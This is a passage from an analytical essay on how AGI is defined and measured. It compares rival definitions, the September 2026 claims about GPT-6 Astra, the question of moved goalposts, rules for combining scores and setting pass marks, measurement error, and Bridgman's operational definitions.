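The comparison explains why someone can be confident that AGI is coming, or even close, without being able to say exactly what would count as AGI. It also suggests that arguing about the boundary is often a waste of time, since the car will soon be well past it.

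However, a driver passes the places along a road in a fixed order. Everyone agrees that North Dakota comes before Minnesota, so people with narrow and wide ideas of the Midwest disagree only about how far along it begins. Rival definitions of AGI don't put systems in a single order. In the example with six systems, the first party counts c but not d and the second counts d but not c, so neither system is further along than the other. Real systems have been uneven in the same way, with excellent exam results and poor long-term memory. Irving's comparison works best if machines eventually become good at everything that any party cares about, because then they will meet every party's definition, whatever order their abilities arrive in. The comparison doesn't apply to Feser, who thinks that this road doesn't lead to AGI.

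### One claim under several definitions

The June 2026 preprint by Aguilera Briones shows how wide the undecided range was for the systems of 2024 and 2025. The table gives the reasons for its verdicts on the claim that those systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The last row is the "deflationary" position that there is no single thing called AGI to test for, because people who argue about AGI are really arguing about which abilities matter.

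| Kind of definition | Is the claim supported? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | It can be | Whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Unclear | Little evidence that machines could replace workers in most jobs |
| Levels (Google DeepMind) | No | The framework placed such systems at "Emerging", its lowest level of AGI |
| Psychological profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Abilities were uneven, with serious gaps in long-term memory |
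| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | No | The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles |
| Deflationary | No verdict | It refuses to set a threshold |

Parties can share a paradigm case and still count different systems as generally intelligent. The first and fourth rows show this best, because both compare the machine with a well-educated adult. The machine has to beat her on some list of tasks under the first, but match her across all ten broad abilities under the fourth. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5, the best system that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, scored 57% on their measure. Someone who hears that a machine "outperforms a well-educated adult" may think it matches her in everything, when the evidence is only that it beats her at a selection of tasks.

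Aguilera Briones says independent raters still need to try the method. Regrouping the definitions by whether they reward results or underlying abilities gave the same split, but the author did that grouping too.

Another worry is that no one defends the task-performance definition in the form the preprint gives it. The claim is also reconstructed from arguments made from 2023 to 2025, rather than quoted. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come fairly close. They called models general because the models could competently perform nearly any task that people can do, describe and score. Their view is more demanding than the preprint's because they also emphasised that models can learn a new task from instructions or a few examples.

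The verdict under Chollet's definition also needs another look, now that several teams have passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He left others to decide for themselves. Three days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

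The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town the birthplace of AGI, and Huang was replying. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and invested $30 billion in the company in February. These financial ties are a good reason to ask what Huang meant, though they don't make him wrong.

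AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, that description isn't a test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and what tools they may use.

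Huang had been more specific in the past. According to Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI* (2026), in 2023 he defined AGI as software that could do reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a different test, in which an AI has to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now." A system could easily pass the first test and fail the second, as most people would. By September, readers could not tell whether Huang was relying on either test.

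On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The list is very mixed. It includes:

- the Turing test;
- the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it;
- Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs that people do for pay;
- Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house;
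- a test in which a robot has to earn a degree as a student;
- psychological tests, DeepMind's levels and ARC-AGI.

Astra itself scored well on some difficult benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. It did less well on others, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The only evidence the Society could cite for the Turing and Lovelace tests came from earlier GPT models. Some of the other abilities on the list had not been tested directly in Astra.

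The Society also distinguished what Astra had done from what OpenAI's systems had done together. That month OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. If the discovery of the proof is cited as evidence of AGI, it is evidence about the internal model rather than Astra.

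The parties give the tests different roles, so it would be a mistake to count up the passes and failures on such a list. Astra can't make coffee because it has no body. This matters to someone who thinks general intelligence includes acting in the physical world, but not to Chen and colleagues, who deny that a body is necessary. A perfect score in mathematics wouldn't persuade someone who cares about learning efficiency. The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and its comparison leaves Astra in the undecided range.

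People with different standards judged Astra differently. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, counts Astra as AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

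Rebecca Johnson also denied that Astra is AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, we can't judge that it isn't AGI either. Her argument supports the deflationary position, which gives no verdict.

### Why agreement breaks down after a pass

People with different definitions may agree on a test for years and start to disagree only when something passes it. The six systems show how this can happen without anyone changing their mind.

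Suppose that when the three parties meet, they have thought only of system a, a machine that can do everything a person can, and system f, a pocket calculator. Someone proposes a test that a would pass and f would fail. All three accept it as both necessary and sufficient, and their definitions do agree about a and f. Then an engineer builds system b, and it passes. The first two parties say that b is AGI. The third says that it isn't, and that it never would have counted. All three are being consistent, because they had agreed only about the systems they had thought of, and b wasn't one of them.

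When we ask whether everything that passes a test must be intelligent, we can check only the kinds of passer we think of, usually people or machines that resemble them. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out, the models that passed law exams in 2023 were not fit to practise law. In 2003 a program of about 960 lines reached the average human score on some IQ tests, though it could only answer IQ questions.

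Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Someone who had proposed this as a test of abstract thought would probably have been imagining a child. The pigeons' success gives us a reason to look for an explanation other than abstract thought, which we wouldn't have done for the child, though it doesn't show that pigeons lack abstract concepts.

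People can also overlook a disagreement about what a test is for when they imagine a human passing it. One person might accept a test with unfamiliar video games because she thinks only a fast learner could pass, and another because he thinks only something with broad common sense could. Humans have both qualities, so the two have no reason to argue while they imagine something like a person playing. They would disagree about a machine that passed by learning the games quickly but had no common sense.

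Before people rely on an agreed test, it would help if they described the strangest and easiest ways to pass it and said what they would conclude in each case. Block did this for the Turing test 44 years before GPT-4.5 passed it by imitating an introverted teenager. But his example, a look-up table, was so strange that it did little to prepare anyone for a language model passing.

### Fair corrections and moved goalposts

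When a system passes a test and someone responds that the test was no good, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is right if they have narrowed their definition to exclude the system while implying that this is what they always meant. But if their definition is unchanged and the system never met it, they have learned that the test wasn't sufficient, and replacing it is a fair correction.

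The trouble is that most people never write their definition down, so it can be hard to tell which has happened. They may not know themselves. Aguilera Briones suggests checking whether someone set the threshold in advance, recorded any changes to it, kept the old results interpretable and applied the new rule only to later results. The preprint asks separately who has the power to change the rule and what they stand to gain. Those checks suit an organisation that runs a benchmark. For a person in an argument, some simpler questions are useful:

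- Did they say beforehand that passing would be enough? Someone who called the test necessary, or called it evidence, has nothing to take back.
- Would their objection also disqualify ordinary people? "It sometimes makes mistakes" would.
- Do they admit that the system passed the test as it stood?
- Have they said what would count as passing the new test, before anyone has taken it?

ARC Prize does well by these standards. It published each new version of ARC-AGI before systems were tested on it, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The drawback, as Aguilera Briones notes, is that scores on the first and second versions are not directly comparable.

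Those who think that AGI has arrived still have a serious complaint. They say that if a machine already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, then also requiring it to have a humanlike memory or solve odd puzzles sets a standard that no system could meet soon, however useful it was. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that some critics would not accept any test result, because they require a machine to work in a particular way, for example by manipulating symbols. The two reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, we should amend the test. This rule is sensible, but it allows much of what people call moving the goalposts, because a critic who has found a shortcut to passing and wants a harder test is following it.

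Forrester makes the accusation against Marcus by name. It says he helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, then switched to the ten criteria, several of which it thinks look more like superintelligence. However, Marcus and Brundage published those criteria at the end of 2024, before that definition and long before Astra. It is fair to say that Marcus has two standards and that one may be too high, but he didn't invent the higher one in response to Astra.

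Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025 and not changing them to assess Astra. They require a system to learn for itself, build tools and collaborate. But Forrester's verdict is generous. It says Astra is just over the threshold for two of the three criteria, then concludes that Astra meets the definition. That definition describes software that acts autonomously across domains, while the stage Forrester says Astra has reached, the first of four, requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision.

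Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that the believers have changed the standard to make it easier to meet. On their account, AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and say that this understanding stayed broadly stable for years. They argue that people only later started to equate AGI with high benchmark scores or with doing paid work.

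They are right that benchmark scores are a poor substitute for the original idea, but it is less clear that there was ever a single standard to weaken. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition also sets no pass mark for how many environments are enough. Individuals can change their own standards, but the field as a whole never agreed on one.

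We should expect an honest person with an imperfect test to correct it once after a surprising pass. But if someone corrects their test after every pass, and always makes it harder, then either they are bad at designing tests or no result would satisfy them. The obvious response is to ask them now what result would change their mind. Marcus and Brundage have answered this question, and Walsh has come close, though he would need to list the eight-year-old's tasks before we could hold him to it. Believers should answer the opposite question, and Huang has not said what Astra would have had to fail for him to conclude that AGI had not arrived.

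## Combining results and setting a pass mark

If Toby Walsh listed the things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't, he would still have to decide how many of them a machine must do, and how well, before he called it an AGI. Anyone who designs a threshold test has to choose what to measure, how to combine the results and where to set the pass mark.

People who accept the same measurements can still reach opposite verdicts about AGI if they combine them differently, though most arguments about AGI tests are about what to measure. For example, two systems might each be scored out of 100 on ten abilities. The uneven system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, so its average is 81. The steady system scores 80 on all ten.

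| Combination rule | Uneven system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Every ability must reach 80 | Fails | Passes |
| At least eight abilities must reach 80 | Passes | Passes |
| The average must reach 81 | Passes | Fails |

### Requiring every part

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. One of its best-known questions asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. A mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, defines such a system as "a single unified software system" that meets every item on a list. There are four:

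- It can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. The participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it can assemble a complicated model car.
- On a large set of exam-style questions, it gets at least 75% right in every subject and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

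The question was still open on 26 July 2026. About 1,900 people had made forecasts on Metaculus, and their median date was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. An easier version, about "weakly general" AI, had a median of 3 September 2027.

About six weeks later, Brockman was talking about the AGI era and Huang was announcing that AGI had arrived. They weren't necessarily contradicting the forecasters, because neither man had mentioned the model car requirement. When a test requires every part, a system passes only once it has met the last requirement. Someone who expected machines to meet the other three requirements in 2026 but the model car requirement only in 2030 should have answered 2030. The forecast may therefore reflect expectations about robots more than expectations about conversation or programming.

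A system can also fail a demanding part of a test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A judge in the Turing test could ask how to make a chemical weapon. Many commercial models would respond with a formal lecture that few people would give, so the judge would know which participant was the machine.

The question describes its criteria as "all completable by at least some humans", but different humans may meet different criteria. A good lawyer who has never written a program would fail the last criterion, so passing the whole test isn't necessary for general intelligence.

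Without the word "unified", a company could bundle a chatbot, a robot controller and a programming tool and call the bundle a general AI. Adding more requirements wouldn't prevent this, because the company could add more specialized systems to the bundle. Any rule for combining results therefore needs a condition on which system produced them.

### Counting: eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and divide them by difficulty. In the order they give them, the groups appear to be:

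- Four for ordinary adults: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without making things up, and learn a new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two for experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four at the limit of what the best people can do: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

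If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side is a good bet only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, however.

A system can pass with any of 56 combinations of the ten tasks, of which 45 contain eight tasks, ten contain nine and one contains all ten. Two systems that pass can therefore be quite different. If one fails only at following films and learning video games, and another fails only at writing great books and screenplays, both pass with eight tasks but have only six in common.

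To reach eight, a system has to do at least two of the four hardest tasks, because there are only six others. If it does just two, it must also do all six of the others. In 50 of the 56 ways to pass, the system does three or four of the hardest tasks.

Hardly any human could pass this test, so a system that fails it could still be as generally intelligent as nearly everyone alive. A reader commenting on the announcement thought that the books, screenplays and discoveries verged on superintelligence, and that Marcus had got a good deal.

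A system could also pass while failing two of the tasks for ordinary adults. Chollet would have good reason to object if one of those was learning a new video game, since he defines intelligence as efficient learning. Publishing the list of tasks a system had completed would therefore be more useful than publishing only the number completed.

A pass mark is usually set below the total number of tasks, such as at eight rather than ten, so that a system can fail a few and still pass. The table shows the effect of different pass marks, assuming for illustration that an AGI has a 90% chance of passing each task, other systems have a 50% chance, and the tasks are independent.

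| Tasks required | AGIs that pass | Other systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 0.1% | 357 |
| At least eight | 93% | 5.5% | 17 |
| At least five | 99.99% | 62% | 1.6 |
| At least one | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Requiring a pass on all ten tasks makes passing extremely strong evidence but fails about two-thirds of AGIs. Requiring eight lets nearly all of them through, and passing is still good evidence. Real tasks are not independent. A model that understands new novels will probably understand new films too, so the actual ratios would be lower.

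Marcus and Brundage agree that doing eight tasks would be "strong evidence" that the G in AGI had been achieved, but they don't call it proof. The bet needs an exact pass mark to decide who pays, but that mark doesn't have to be exactly where AGI begins. If a system did seven tasks, Brundage would lose the bet, although the evidence of general intelligence would be almost as good as if it had done eight.

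Counting the tasks also takes judgment. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Ten separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring is allowed, and the judges can consider how general the systems are. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. A machine could therefore win the bet for Brundage and still be unable to meet the Metaculus requirement about the car.

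The task about proofs also has an all-parts rule. After a mathematician complained that the original version was too hard, the two men proposed testing a system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all 20. A system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of passing.

According to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down closes one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The judges could reasonably treat the discovery as Nobel-calibre, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. They would then have to decide how much humans were involved, and whether Astra and the internal model that found the proof are close enough to count together.

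### Averaging ten abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score that averages results across ten abilities, with 100 signifying AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed only those two models, both far behind the current ones.

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The paper itself warns that this can mislead, because a system that scores 90 overall but 0 for storing long-term memories would have a form of amnesia. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

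Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights, a slow system and an amnesic one count as equally impaired. A slow system can still learn and reason, given time, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds thinks general intelligence consists of abilities and whatever keeps them working together under stress, and he would give more weight to the more central abilities. His illustrative weights are based on studies of human intelligence. The table applies these weights to the published scores, with each ability rescaled to 100.

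| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 13% |
| Reasoning | 0 | 70 | 14% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 8% |
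| Speed | 30 | 30 | 6% |
| Total with equal weights | 27 | 57 | |
| Total with Reynolds's weights | 30 | 64 | |

Reynolds's weights raise both scores. They reduce the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5 loses less for lacking it, although his complaint about amnesia would lead us to expect a higher weight. He says the weights are only a starting point, and he is right that equal weighting is a substantive choice. But the example suggests that changing the weights is a poor way to deal with a missing ability, because the other abilities can still make up for it unless its weight is very large.

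*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses weights that make a much bigger difference. Its measure of generality gives half the total to sensing and movement and half to the average of several kinds of reasoning. A system with full marks for reasoning and none for sensing and movement would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

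Another approach is to change the kind of average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with a parameter, p, that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, the average is

[(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Lowering p from 1 therefore moves the test gradually from requiring a minimum average to requiring that minimum from every ability.

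Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages those results. GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

These lower figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A constant a thousand times larger, but still negligible as a level of ability, would have given about 32. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 would add three points to its ordinary average but lift its geometric mean from 16 to about 55. It is reasonable for fixing the worst weakness to matter most, but not for the score to depend so much on which tiny constant replaces zero.

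Fourati also argues that 24 is more realistic than 58 because versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This argument is weak because the scores depend on how hard the benchmark's puzzles are. If the designers had included more easy puzzles, GPT-5 would have scored higher without becoming any more general.

Human beings provide a better check on these rules. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, in which patients have great difficulty forming new memories. He doesn't think such deficits show that someone lacks general intelligence. A person blind from birth might score zero for visual processing, and a strict geometric mean would then give her a total of zero, however good her other abilities were. That is a much worse error than the ordinary average produces in her case. Strict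 rules are reasonable only for abilities that general intelligence requires, and memory is more plausibly one of these than sight or hearing.

The dispute about averages matters less for the pass mark than for measuring progress. A system can average 100 only by scoring 100 on everything, so at the official mark an average and an all-parts rule produce the same result. Slightly lower marks also leave little room for a serious weakness. With a total above 95, no ability can be below 50, because nine perfect scores and a 50 average 95. But at 90, one ability can be missing entirely, as in the paper's amnesia example. Our uneven system could pass only if the mark were 81 or lower.

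The score of 57 is more open to the critics' objection. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That fairly summarizes the score, but the remaining points may take more or less work than the earlier ones. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to provide most of the missing abilities, but think long-term memory will need a breakthrough.

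Khoja, who helped to write the definition, forecasts when a model will score above 95, not when one will reach 100. He gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and said in a later note on his essay with Hiscott that newer models had made him more confident. Choosing 95 was sensible because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, which is more than a college degree implies. Many of the well-educated adults in their definition would presumably score below 100.

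### Percentiles, and which humans they refer to

Gallie doubted that anyone could put a display of speed and a display of direction on one scale. Percentiles offer a way to avoid this problem. If a system is faster than 90% of people and has a better memory than 90% of people, it ranks equally high on both, without any direct comparison of speed with memory.

DeepMind's levels set pass marks as percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

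The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's percentile. Suppose that 5% of adults can read music. A system that can slowly work out a simple tune does better than 95% of adults, which would put it above the Expert cut-off at the 90th percentile. Among people who read music, it might be near the bottom. The choice hardly matters for skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a friend's face, because the two groups are almost the same.

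Comparing a system with skilled people seems right for a single task, since a translator has to do more than outperform people who don't speak the language. But when we combine tasks, a system might reach the 50th percentile of surgeons at diagnosis, translators at translation and accountants at accounting, and hardly anyone has all three skills at that level. Although "50th percentile" sounds ordinary, a machine at the Competent level across most tasks would have a much wider range of skills than any human.

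Something similar happens even if we compare the machine with all adults. Half of them are above the median at any one task. If performance on ten tasks were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median at all ten. People who do well at one task tend to do well at others, so the true proportion would be higher, but still far below half.

Percentiles also depend on what people can do at the time. If everyone took up chess, a program that had beaten 90% of adults might beat only 70%, and it would drop a level without having changed. This is acceptable if we want to know how machines compare with people now, but awkward if we want a fixed standard.

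Converting results to percentiles isn't enough to combine them. Whether a system reaches a level across "most" tasks still depends on how many tasks it reaches that level on, and the framework sets no minimum.

### The heap paradox and exact lines

One grain of sand isn't a heap. If some grains aren't a heap, adding one more won't turn them into one. But if we apply this second claim a million times, we have to conclude that a million grains aren't a heap either.

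The paradox is usually attributed to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and it also applies to scores. A system that scores 1 out of 100 isn't an AGI, and a tenth of a point surely can't make the difference. If we repeat this step, we conclude that a system with a perfect score isn't an AGI. We could also start from 100 and work down, and conclude that a system that scores 1 is an AGI.

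Philosophers mostly agree that the claim about small steps is the one to give up, but they disagree about why. Timothy Williamson has argued that there is an exact line, but we can't know where it is. On another view, a statement that uses a vague term is true only if it is true wherever we might reasonably draw the line. So it is true that some grain turns the collection into a heap, since every way of drawing the line has such a grain, but this isn't true of any particular grain. On a third view, truth comes in degrees, and "This is a heap" becomes slightly more true with each added grain.

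We can design a test without settling this question. On all three views, some collections are clearly heaps and some clearly aren't, and the same goes for AGI. Chen and colleagues rely on this in their Nature article. They hold that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but that we can recognise clear cases without one (quoted in Daily Nous).

Only some disagreement about AGI comes from vagueness. Someone who accepts the ten-ability score may be unsure whether 88 is high enough, and an agreed pass mark would remove that uncertainty. Chollet and OpenAI disagree about what to measure, so they would still disagree wherever the mark was set.

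For people who accept the measure, the objection that the exact line is arbitrary is true but not very serious, because the range it is chosen from is not arbitrary. Many countries, for example, let people vote at 18. People don't suddenly acquire good judgement on their eighteenth birthday, and 17 or 19 would have worked about as well, but 4 or 60 would not.

Picking an exact age from that range lets everyone know in advance who will be able to vote, and it prevents an official from turning away an 18-year-old because he thinks she is immature. The mark of eight in the bet between Marcus and Brundage has a similar advantage. Seven or nine might have been just as reasonable, but if they had agreed only on "most of the tasks", they would probably have argued about what "most" meant.

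Comparing the harm from different mistakes can help us choose a pass mark within the range. We should set it towards the top if wrongly calling a system an AGI would do more harm than missing a real one, and towards the bottom if missing one would be worse.

After scoring, we can check whether the choice of pass mark changes the result. GPT-5's score of 57 would fail at every mark from 60 to 100, so its failure doesn't depend on which of those marks we choose. A score of 88 would pass at 85 but fail at 90, so it is more informative to report the score and say that it falls in the doubtful range than just to report a pass or fail. A headline that AGI has arrived because a score rose from 89 to 91 would make a small improvement sound like a large one.

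Some people prefer several thresholds to one. DeepMind's levels divide a scale of performance, and a reader who dislikes the label "AGI" can report the level instead. Each boundary is as exact as a single pass mark, but less depends on any one of them. The Hornet proposes four thresholds of a different sort, for reasoning, acting in the world, inner experience, and social and moral behaviour. By its account, AI has met the reasoning threshold but has a long way to go on acting in the world. It presents each threshold as higher than the one before, but they are better understood as four different questions, each of which may need its own pass mark. Inner experience is not simply more practical ability, and a machine might have either without the other.

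### Errors near the pass mark

A measured score depends partly on luck. The questions might suit the system, or it might make a mistake that it wouldn't make again. A system's true score is the average it would get if it took equivalent versions of the test over and over. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score.

Suppose the pass mark is 90 and a system's true score is 88, so it should fail. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 3, the pass mark is two-thirds of a standard error above the true score, and the system will reach it about 25% of the time.

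Suppose the developer can try five times and report the best result. The chance of failing once is about 0.75, so the chance of failing all five independent tries is 0.75⁵, or about 0.23. The system would pass 77% of the time without having improved.

The table compares the rules for this system and for one with a true score of 92, which ought to pass.

| What counts | Chance of passing with a true score of 88 | Chance of passing with a true score of 92 |
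|---|---|---|
| One try | 25% | 75% |
| Best of five tries | 77% | 99.9% |
| Average of five tries | 7% | 93% |

Averaging the five tries is clearly better than taking the best, which discards most of the information gained by repeating the test. Luck also matters much less when a system's true score is far from the pass mark. A system with a true score of 80 would pass less than once in 2,000 single tries, and would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing on the best of five.

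The same problem arises when many developers each try once. Suppose twenty systems all have a true score of 85. Each has a slightly less than 5% chance of reaching 90, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. This especially affects questions about the first system to pass, like the one on Metaculus, because that system may just have been the luckiest. The obvious remedy is to test that system again.

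A stricter remedy is to require a margin above the mark. If a system has to score 95 before we accept that its true score is at least 90, one with a true score of 88 will almost never pass. But a system with a true score of 92, which deserves to pass, would pass on only about 16% of single tries. Reducing the error with more questions or more tries is better, when practical, because it makes both kinds of mistake less likely.

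Repeating a test doesn't remove differences caused by the test conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers complained that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a proprietary harness that rival developers couldn't use. If ARC Prize had set a pass mark anywhere from 63% to 96%, Astra would have passed at every reasoning setting with that harness and failed at every setting with the standard one. Testers have to decide which conditions count before they look at the scores.

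Graders are another source of error. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that people can assess for themselves and accept that different people may give the same system different scores. If a grader is generous, repeating the test with the same grader will not correct the inflated scores.

Error also affects the choice of combination rule. Suppose a system's true score is 92 on each of ten abilities, with an independent standard error of 3 on each. If the rule requires an average of at least 90, the errors mostly cancel out and the system passes 98% of the time. If the rule requires at least 90 on every ability, a large enough error on any one of them fails the system, and it passes only about 5% of the time. An all-parts rule with pass marks close to the standard we want will therefore fail most of the systems that meet that standard.

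The exam requirement in the Metaculus question suggests a better arrangement, with a high pass mark for the average and a lower one for each part. If we required an average of 90 and at least 80 on every ability, the system with ten true scores of 92 would still pass about 98% of the time. A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would average 90 but fail every time.

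## Whether a threshold test can take the place of the concept

Suppose OpenAI, Chollet and everyone else accepted a test that required an average score of 90 and at least 80 on every ability. They might then stop asking whether a system is an AGI and ask only whether it passed. The test would have become a stand-in, meaning a test that people use in place of a concept for some purpose.

Drink-driving laws contain a familiar stand-in. In many countries it is an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. We could make three different claims about that limit:

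- It is evidence. A driver over the limit is probably drunk.
- It decides the case. The courts should convict every driver over the limit, drunk or not.
- It gives the meaning. Being drunk is nothing more than being over the limit.

A heavy drinker may be over the legal alcohol limit but drive perfectly well. If exceeding the limit is only evidence that she is drunk, her driving is evidence that she is sober, and we may conclude that she isn't drunk. If the limit is a legal rule, she is guilty however well she drives. If exceeding the limit is what "drunk" means, she is drunk, and her driving is irrelevant. Most people would accept the limit as evidence and as a legal rule, but hardly anyone thinks it defines the word.

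"AGI is a score of 90" could express any of these claims. Turing's readers face a similar choice of interpretation, because he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about the imitation game.

### Bridgman's operational definitions

The physicist Percy Bridgman held that concepts throughout physics get their meaning from tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, at which every known gauge broke down. He therefore had a practical reason to ask what it meant to say that the pressure had reached a certain level when nothing could measure it.

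Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, held that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". On this view, length is only the procedure we use to measure it. To find the length of a house, we lay a rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark and count how many times we do this.

Bridgman took Einstein as his model. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happened at the same time or didn't. Einstein asked how an observer would find out, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that physicists would have been ready for relativity if they had asked this earlier. He applied the same reasoning to Newton's absolute time, which was supposed to flow evenly whatever else happened. Every method of measuring time is relative, so he concluded that talk of absolute time was meaningless rather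 than false.

Making "AGI" synonymous with a procedure would appeal to someone tired of arguing about it. Brockman and Marcus could find out whether Astra qualifies by carrying out the procedure. Anyone who said that a machine had passed but lacked "real" general intelligence would have to name an operation that could detect the lack, or admit that their claim was meaningless.

Bridgman also warned against using a concept outside the range in which its operations work. Astronomers can't measure the distance to a star with a rod, so they use light, and he thought "length" meant something different when they did. The warning also applies to giving machines exams designed for people. It is perhaps more useful there, because a rod obviously can't reach a star, but a machine can take the bar exam with no visible sign that the exam is being used outside its range.

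### Two tests, two concepts

Most philosophers rejected Bridgman's view of meaning. One objection is that the view produces too many concepts, which *Operationism again* traces to L. J. Russell in 1928. If operations define concepts, then measuring length with a ruler, by triangulation and by radar defines three different concepts.

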